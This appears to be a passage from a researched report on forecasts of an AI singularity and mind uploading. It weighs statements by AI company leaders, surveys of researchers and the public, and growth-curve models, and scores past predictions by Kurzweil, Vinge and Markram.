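Hassabis explained the phrase at Stanford University later that week, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. By the singularity he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. He thought it might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and take a decade instead of a century. He said we were only in the foothills because AGI did not exist yet and a lot of work remained. As evidence, he said several technologies were coming together. Agents had become useful, coding tools were starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up some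 areas of science and mathematics.

Hassabis has since moved his predicted date for AGI closer. He expected it within two or three years in an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) summarised for Chinese readers. His standard for AGI is demanding, because he wants a system with the full range of human cognition, including original thought. He has proposed giving a system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and testing whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Many systems that other people call AGI would presumably fail this test.

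Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive, rather than AI that improves itself without help. He also admitted that his wording had been "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare. That may be a good reason for the wording, but it means the phrase is not purely a forecast. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements.

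### What happened to uploading?

Kurzweil made uploading part of his timetable, but it is much less prominent in the statements of 2025 and 2026. Altman's essay, Clark's speech and the Stripe letter do not mention it. At Stanford, Hassabis said he hoped AGI would help explain consciousness and dreaming. That would be useful to anyone trying to emulate a brain, but he presented it as a scientific question about the mind.

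Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed uploading in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He called it "almost certainly possible in principle", but thought that technological and social obstacles would probably prevent it in the five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into that same period, so he was forecasting that uploading would probably remain out of reach even after that much progress.

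Amodei also rejected an almost instant singularity, in which a superior intelligence solves every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days. Building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the researcher is. He avoided what he called "sci-fi" baggage, including uploaded minds, partly because he thought it led people to take claims about AI less seriously.

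Altman once sounded much more confident. In March 2018, Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Altman had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains well enough for someone to recover their memories later, using a procedure that would kill the customer. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Nectome. Twenty-five people had paid a refundable deposit of $10,000 to join the list. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told the magazine. Because the deposit was refundable, joining the list is fairly weak evidence of belief, but his statement leaves little doubt about what he expected at the time.

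By 2025 Altman was instead speculating that a major advance in materials science might lead to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", and that some people would decide to "plug in". He called this process "the merge", as he had in a 2017 blog post. A brain–computer interface carries signals between a living brain and a machine, so it doesn't require an emulation or raise the question of whether a copy would be the same person. Kahn reports that both Altman and Musk have described merging with computers as eventually necessary, because they see it as our only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. The case for merging is mainly about keeping up with AI, whereas uploading appealed to people who hoped to escape death.

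Musk still talks about copying minds as well. In a 2022 interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, he said he thought it was possible to transfer a person's memories and personality to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, though he conceded that being in a different body would make a difference. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he suggested that a Neuralink implant might one day take an approximate snapshot of a mind, which could then be put into an Optimus, and guessed that this was less than 20 years away. An approximate snapshot from an implant that records from a small part of the brain might supply enough data for a simulation of someone but not for an emulation.

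Even Kurzweil now often emphasises merging with AI. When *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in 2024, he told *The Observer* that humans would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He now advises Subsense, which develops brain–computer interfaces. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he argues that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and calls this "a way of us expanding who we are". On that view, humanity has begun to merge with AI by making it. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same article that someone who enhances their brain too far may end their life without knowing it.

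### What do AI researchers expect?

Company leaders are few and have a financial interest in the subject, so surveys of researchers are a useful check. The best-known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those they contacted.

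Grace and colleagues asked some of the participants how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Just over half of those asked rated the argument's chances as "about even" or better, but fewer than a third thought it likely to be correct. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had produced similar results.

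The wording leaves room for several views. The argument begins with "if", so someone could accept it and still think that AI is at least a century away from doing most research. Someone else might expect AI to make progress five times faster, which would transform the world, and still have to reject the argument because it specifies a factor of ten. The survey is also more than three years old, and its participants answered before AI agents could do much useful research. It is good evidence that the idea had serious support among AI researchers in 2023, but not of what they think today.

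In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the professional society that had examined the singularity in 2009, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Researchers who hold this view could still expect new methods to lead to an intelligence explosion.

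Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger asked about the loop more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants broadly agreed that AI agents would develop from assistants into more independent developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the AI companies.

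That difference has at least two possible explanations. People at the companies can see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more. They also chose to work at places whose plans depend on rapid progress, and may have been more inclined to expect it before they arrived. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations. The interviewers also chose participants for their expertise, so the proportions do not describe AI researchers as a whole.

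The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began questioning a larger panel of experts in 2025. It described several scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the scenario with the fastest progress, AI could do years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of their fellow panellists would choose this scenario as the closest match to the world at that time. This would be close to Clark's idea of a singularity, but the scenario did not require machines to keep improving themselves.

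### What does the public expect?

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has tracked public opinion on these subjects in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported the 2021 and 2023 results in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), drawing on nationally representative samples totaling 3,500 Americans. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. Of those surveyed, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

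*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Respondents estimated the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimate for 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public. For 2100, it was 70% among researchers and 60% among the public. The public gave a median probability of 25% that such AI would never exist, compared with 10% among researchers.

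The two studies seem to disagree about how soon the public expects sentient AI, since a median forecast of five years in 2023 implies better than even odds by 2028. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions, because people asked to name a year may give a different impression from people asked how likely something is by a given date. The wording also matters in Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's 2023 survey of 300 American adults about ChatGPT. Two-thirds attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to it, which is a much weaker view than believing it is sentient.

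None of these answers measures belief in a singularity, because a machine could be conscious without being superintelligent, or the reverse. Polls about superintelligence often measure what people want rather than what they expect. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Someone could want limits on superhuman AI because they expect it soon, or because they think even a small chance of it is dangerous.

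There is even less information about uploading. The Sentience Institute asked people how much moral concern they had for various kinds of AI, including exact digital copies of human brains, but their answers don't show whether they expect to see such a copy. Neuroscientists have estimated whether brain emulation is feasible, but their views are weak evidence of public opinion.

*What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), by the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, reports four studies of who approves of uploading. Participants read a short story about a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body, then judged how acceptable this was and completed questionnaires about their personality and values. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who valued purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more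 likely to condemn the scientist.

Participants who were anxious about death were more accepting of uploading, and so were those who condemned suicide. They seem to have seen uploading as a way to stay alive, since we would expect people who condemn suicide to object more strongly if they thought the scientist was killing himself and leaving a copy behind. These are correlations, however, and the story may have encouraged that reading by describing the procedure as a transfer. A follow-up by the same group, *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), found that people with a more manipulative personality were also more likely to approve.

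Laakasuo's experiments help explain why the idea of uploading attracts some people more than others, but they don't measure how many people believe it will happen. A keen reader of science fiction might love the idea but consider it impossible, and a religious person might find it repulsive and fear that it is only decades away.

### The combined expectation

None of these surveys asked whether people expect AI to bring about a singularity that then makes uploading possible, and the answer can't be inferred from the separate results on each. If half of a population expected a singularity and 30% expected uploading, the share expecting both could be anywhere from zero to 30%, and even those who expected both might not think that one would lead to the other.

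Newspaper coverage is an indirect measure of how often the public has encountered the two ideas. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had led the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future, collected paragraphs mentioning AI that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and June 2016. They paid online workers to record the hopes and fears in each one. Their list of hopes and fears included a singularity that benefits or harms humanity and, as a separate item, a good or bad merging of humans with AI.

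Their main findings were that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Hopes for health care and education had grown, as had worries about losing control of AI, its ethics and its effect on jobs. The category of merging covers much more than uploading, since a brain implant would count. The study can therefore show whether *Times* journalists connected AI with either idea, but not how often they told readers that a singularity would let people upload their minds. Its coverage also ends more than six years before ChatGPT's release, and long before the heads of AI companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived.

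## Do long-run trends point to a singularity?

Estimates of world population and output going back thousands of years show growth speeding up until around the middle of the twentieth century. Since then, population growth has slowed and output has grown at a fairly steady rate. Computing has improved exponentially since well before then. A forecaster can therefore get very different answers by choosing a different quantity, period or type of curve.

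### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technological progress speeds up, as biological evolution does. People use the products of one stage to create the next, and success attracts money that speeds progress up further. Any single technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises quickly, and levels off as engineers exhaust the technology's potential. Kurzweil claims that a new technology then takes over, and that this succession keeps overall growth exponential.

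Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by calculations per second per $1,000. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth rate itself was increasing, which he calls double exponential growth.

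Kurzweil explains double exponential growth in computing with a simple model. Computing power per dollar depends on how much people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Constant spending produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth becomes double exponential. The curve he fitted gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000 and, if we extend it, about 10^58 in 2100. Even this curve never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil says growth rates "remain finite".

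A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential if new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling tenfold. If each raises it by the same fixed amount instead, the series adds up to a straight line, and if replacements take longer and longer to arrive, progress slows down. Kurzweil infers the exponential pattern from the history of computing, in which a successor had arrived each time. That history is reasonable evidence about computing, but it doesn't guarantee another successor.

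He also applies the law to technology as a whole, claiming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the starting rate add up to 20,460 years of progress at the old rate, which is presumably the source of his figure of about 20,000 years for this century. But nobody can measure a "year of progress". To plot progress in general, someone has to decide which inventions count, and recent ones are easier to remember. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity but warns about data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

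### Which curves reach infinity?

Suppose that a quantity x, such as population or output, grows according to

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

The percentage growth rate is a·x^e, where a scales the rate and e determines how it changes with x. If e is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the rate rises as x increases, and growth is hyperbolic. If e is negative, the rate falls as x increases.

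When e is not zero, the solution is

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − a·e·t

where x0 is the starting value. If e is positive, the right-hand side shrinks to zero at t = 1/(a·e·x0^e), and x becomes infinite at that moment. An exponential never does.

Each curve in the table below starts at 1, with a set to 0.03 per year, so growth begins at about 3% a year. The last column is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, which follows dx/dt = 0.03·x·(1 − x/100).

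| Years | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 6.25 | 3.32 | 2.56 | 3.24 |
| 60 | 100 | 6.05 | 3.61 | 5.76 |
| 66.7 | infinite | 7.39 | 4.00 | 6.95 |

We can't tell from a short record whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential. After ten years, the hyperbolic curve is only 2.5% above the exponential, and a single recession or a revision of the data could hide that gap. After 60 years, the hyperbolic curve is more than 16 times higher.

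Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how long a record would have to be to detect acceleration. They imagine an observer who sees every improvement in a technology, knows the initial rate of improvements, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer wants at most a 5% chance of error either way. If e is 0.39 and each improvement doubles x, this takes nine improvements, by which time only about 9% of the expected wait for infinity remains. Smaller steps give more warning. If each improvement adds 1%, their formula requires roughly 130 improvements, but about 60% of the expected wait is still to come. A real observer has much less information. If the acceleration might be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough.

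Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a hyperbolic model can be useful if it fits a large part of the trajectory before it breaks down. He also shows that infinity is harder to reach than the model suggests, because the model assumes that each gain feeds back into growth instantly. In practice, each round of improvement takes time. If a round can never be shorter than some fixed minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Growth can then be much faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite, no matter how much each round adds.

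Ord notes that Kurzweil also doubted there would be a mathematical singularity. In 2003 he preferred an equation in which growth is proportional to x·log x, which gives a double exponential, because he couldn't see how to get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

### Modis against Kurzweil

The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil has fitted the wrong curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually reaches natural limits, so apparent exponential growth is really the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. In his 2001 essay, he accepted that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computing, but thought we would not approach that limit this century.

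The reply is fair, but it does not settle how high the ceiling is. A ceiling just above today's level would mean that rapid progress is nearly over, while one a trillion times higher would allow almost everything Kurzweil forecasts. Early data are of little use in estimating the ceiling. In the table, raising the S-curve's ceiling from 100 to 1,000 would change the curve's value after 60 years only from 5.76 to 6.02.

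Modis ran into this problem himself. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that the figure in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional and said later data could change the curve. Still, internet use should be a relatively easy case, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows the maximum for technology as a whole.

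### Population and world output

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. In their formula, population is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves and becomes infinite on the date itself. They gave that date as Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

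Starting from about 3 billion people in 1960, this pattern gives 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The world reached 6 billion only a few years late, in about 1999, but had just 7 billion people in 2010. The formula had fitted two millennia of data but began to fail within a decade of its publication. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

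*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) finds that world output also stayed close to a hyperbola from AD 1 until about 1950, then moved onto a slower path that is now roughly exponential. The fitted hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1979, so output had to leave it before then. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also fits hyperbolas to population and output, but its data stop in 1973 and so leave out most of the slower period.

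Roodman's model is the most careful attempt to project this history forward. It uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. It also includes random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories, and actual output stayed mainly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

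That range covers random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but it assumes the model's form is correct. Roodman tested the form by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model implied, and all four observations since 1990 were low compared with its forecasts. The simple curve he drew through the data reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019. By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a historical trend of 2.07% a year.

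A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of this research, suggests that the gap exists partly because Roodman's model leaves out the tendency of slow periods to follow slow periods. The commenter thinks that including this tendency would delay the projected explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

The early output data are also largely population estimates, because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people at $400 each. His series is therefore less independent of von Foerster's than it looks, since much of its acceleration is the same population growth that von Foerster extrapolated.

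*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a technical version of the research, also reports a median year of 2047, but Roodman doesn't treat that as a straightforward forecast. He calls it reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. The conflict between the two leads him to the more modest conclusion that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests.

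### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs of a singularity in recent American data instead of extrapolating a long-run trend. He starts from the cost of a standard computation, which fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, and asks whether such rapid improvement in one part of the economy could make the whole economy accelerate.

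Nordhaus's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another. Suppose the inputs are labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity is above one, producers shift towards information capital as it improves, until it does nearly all the work and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make almost no difference. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let information capital improve by 10% a year, and economic growth exploded after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though innovation never does.

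Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and applied six tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerating | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
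| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No broad acceleration in industries outside information technology | Negative |

The economy passed two of the six tests, both weakly. (Futurism reported two of seven, based on an earlier draft.) Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away. The final version appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021).

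The productivity result is strong evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014. The estimate of a century is much weaker, because Nordhaus assumed that recent trends would continue at their current pace, while the hypothesis he was testing is that they will speed up. His data also end in 2014 and 2015, long before companies began to use AI agents. There seems to be no published rerun of the tests on data from 2025 and 2026, and a year or two of good productivity figures would not be enough to answer the question.

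*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a more direct test: estimate the exponent 1 + e from the data and check whether it is reliably above one. This would avoid Nordhaus's assumptions about capital and labour, but researchers would still need a good measure of the quantity that is supposed to be growing.

### What a fitted curve leaves out

A growth curve summarises the effects of some process, and it stops fitting the data if that process changes. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the long acceleration of growth to a feedback loop, and its end to a change in that loop. For most of history, higher output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. During the demographic transition, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer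 produced more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

Research has also become harder. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. They found declines in fields including computer chips, agriculture and cancer research. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year, doubling every 13 years, to keep progress steady.

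Progress doesn't have to slow down when new ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept Moore's law going for decades by putting more people and money into it. But the increasing difficulty is a problem for Kurzweil's model, which assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and that new ideas never get harder to find. Spending on computers can grow faster than the economy only for a while.

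*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population of researchers, so it is unsurprising that the growth rate has not risen since 1880. Growth could still accelerate if higher output starts to produce more researchers again, which AI might make possible because people can copy software.

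Long-run data are good evidence that growth has accelerated before and that today's steady rate need not last. They don't show whether AI will restart the feedback loop behind past acceleration, because AI systems doing research were not part of the process that produced the data. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares forecasts that start from the same economic history. In one, AI adds only about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, while another allows for growth of 30% a year or more.

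## How have forecasts of this kind turned out?

Historical growth curves don't show when to expect a singularity, so most published dates depend on the forecaster's judgement. Forecasters have been naming years for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those years have passed. For decades, they usually expected too much too soon. In the 2020s, some of the most careful forecasters instead underestimated how quickly AI would progress, while the best-known date for a simulated human brain passed without one.

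### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied forecasts that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. The collection went back to 1950 and held 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He did not adjust dates that were only for superintelligence or for AI slightly below the human level, since there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

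Forecasters' dates commonly differed by fifty years. The most common choice, made in 34 of the 95 forecasts, was a date 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The fifteen forecasts that had failed by 2012, most of them made before the slump in AI funding of the 1980s and 1990s, showed much the same pattern. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to check the forecast during the forecaster's career.

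Someone who wrote "in twenty years" in 2010 may turn out to be right, so a cluster isn't an error in itself. The fact that forecasters chose the same interval decades apart is more suspicious. The data were also unavoidably biased, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and every forecast in the collection had therefore either failed or remained open.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought the column showed who was an expert, but it showed whether a forecast relied on expert intuition or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

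Armstrong then regrouped the data by type of forecaster. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. Either better knowledge or self-selection could explain these differences, and the data are too sparse to tell which. After the correction, forecasts still clustered in that range, which contained 36% of the total.

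The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive are forecasting something that has never happened, and most get no feedback.

### Do people predict their own rescue?

Critics of the singularity often suspect that forecasters are hoping to be saved from death. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) turned this suspicion into a law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He defined the "point" as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and proposed that most favourable predictions about technology fall within it. Kelly admitted that he had not checked many predictions.

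Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict version on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* applies a different test to a later version of the data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty, so older forecasters would predict much shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

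The law may fit forecasts of uploading better. Maes reportedly collected public predictions of when people would transfer their minds to computers, and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy. The evidence is weak, because Kelly got the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the data are lost. But AI Impacts reasonably argues that uploading might save the forecaster's life, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. Wishful thinking could therefore distort predicted dates for uploading but not for human-level AI.

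### Kurzweil's scores

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has published more than a hundred predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, and people have since scored its predictions for both years.

Ray Kurzweil first assessed his predictions for 2009 at the beginning of 2010, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces that assessment. He published a longer one that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), and was still quoting its score of 86% when Fortune (2017) interviewed him. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives independent scores for the 2009 predictions from nine volunteers Armstrong recruited and from a second group who worked through a website called Youtopia. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers.

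| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

"Right" includes what Kurzweil called "essentially correct" and what the volunteers called "weakly true". The remaining statements were partly right or impossible to decide. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, each of the nine volunteers worked through the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early did not all score the same ones.

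Part of the gap comes from how strictly the scorers treated dates. Kurzweil argued that he had made predictions by decade, so anything that arrived a few years late was essentially correct. He had expected a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and called this a near miss because IBM was building one for 2012. He likewise wrote that if a computer first passed for a human in conversation (the Turing test) in 2033 instead of 2029, he would lose his bet on it but his vision would still be essentially correct.

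He also interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct partly because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and could buy jackets with pockets for gadgets. To show that people typically had about a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies", he counted the printer on the desk. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, although a market forecast cited by IEEE Spectrum put them at only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

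The volunteers may also have made errors in the other direction. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that they might not have known about products that existed but were still rare. Dividing the text into separate predictions was another problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, although predicting that local roads would stay conventional took little foresight.

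Percentages of this kind don't measure how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Dan Luu, who scored several well-known futurists, used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and gave him only 7%. The choice of predictions can evidently change the score a great deal.

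Luu attributes the misses to Kurzweil's tendency to round evidence up until it fitted an accelerating curve. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

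Another commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had been much better on software. In 1999, when few people would have taken the idea seriously, Kurzweil expected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, to be in wide use by 2019. All the volunteers who scored his predictions for 2019 agreed that five were false. Those five concerned convincing virtual reality, mostly involving touch or three-dimensional images. This pattern matters for his later dates because uploading depends on brain scanners and nanotechnology as well as on software.

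### Vinge's thirty years and Markram's ten

In 1993 Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the singularity as the creation of beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Nobody had built such a being by 2023, when the thirty years ended, and no AI system released since then meets that standard.

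His defenders could point out that he predicted only the *means* to create superhuman AI, which arguably existed on time if someone builds it in the next few years by scaling up the methods of 2023. The range he gave in the same essay, from 2005 to 2030, is also still open, and several of today's prominent forecasters expect the event before it closes. His forecast has failed if read most literally, but he might turn out to be one of the more accurate forecasters of his generation if it is read more loosely.

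Henry Markram's forecast is easier to judge. Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had led the Blue Brain Project since 2005. The project aimed to reconstruct brain tissue in a supercomputer in biological detail, starting with the rat. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain this way within ten years.

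In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. A later version covered 4.2 million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The team filled in most of the connections using statistical rules, because nobody had mapped them all in a single animal. Even a complete human model built this way would have represented a typical brain rather than a particular person's, so it would not have been an upload.

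Markram got a second chance to simulate a human brain in 2013, when the European Union launched the Human Brain Project with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter the following year criticising the project's narrow aims and management, and Markram lost control of it in 2015. By the time it ended in 2023, the project had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, brain-inspired computers and a shared set of research tools, but it had not simulated a human brain. Markram's earlier project, Blue Brain, ended in 2024.

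Markram was seeking support for a very expensive programme and had reason to name an early date to attract it, so his statement was probably partly a pitch. But he knew more about simulating brain tissue than almost anyone else, and he was wrong by a factor of thousands.

### When forecasters expected too little

Tournaments provide better evidence than prophecies because the organisers fix the questions in advance and ask for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related technical progress. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172.

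Four of these concerned AI benchmarks. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

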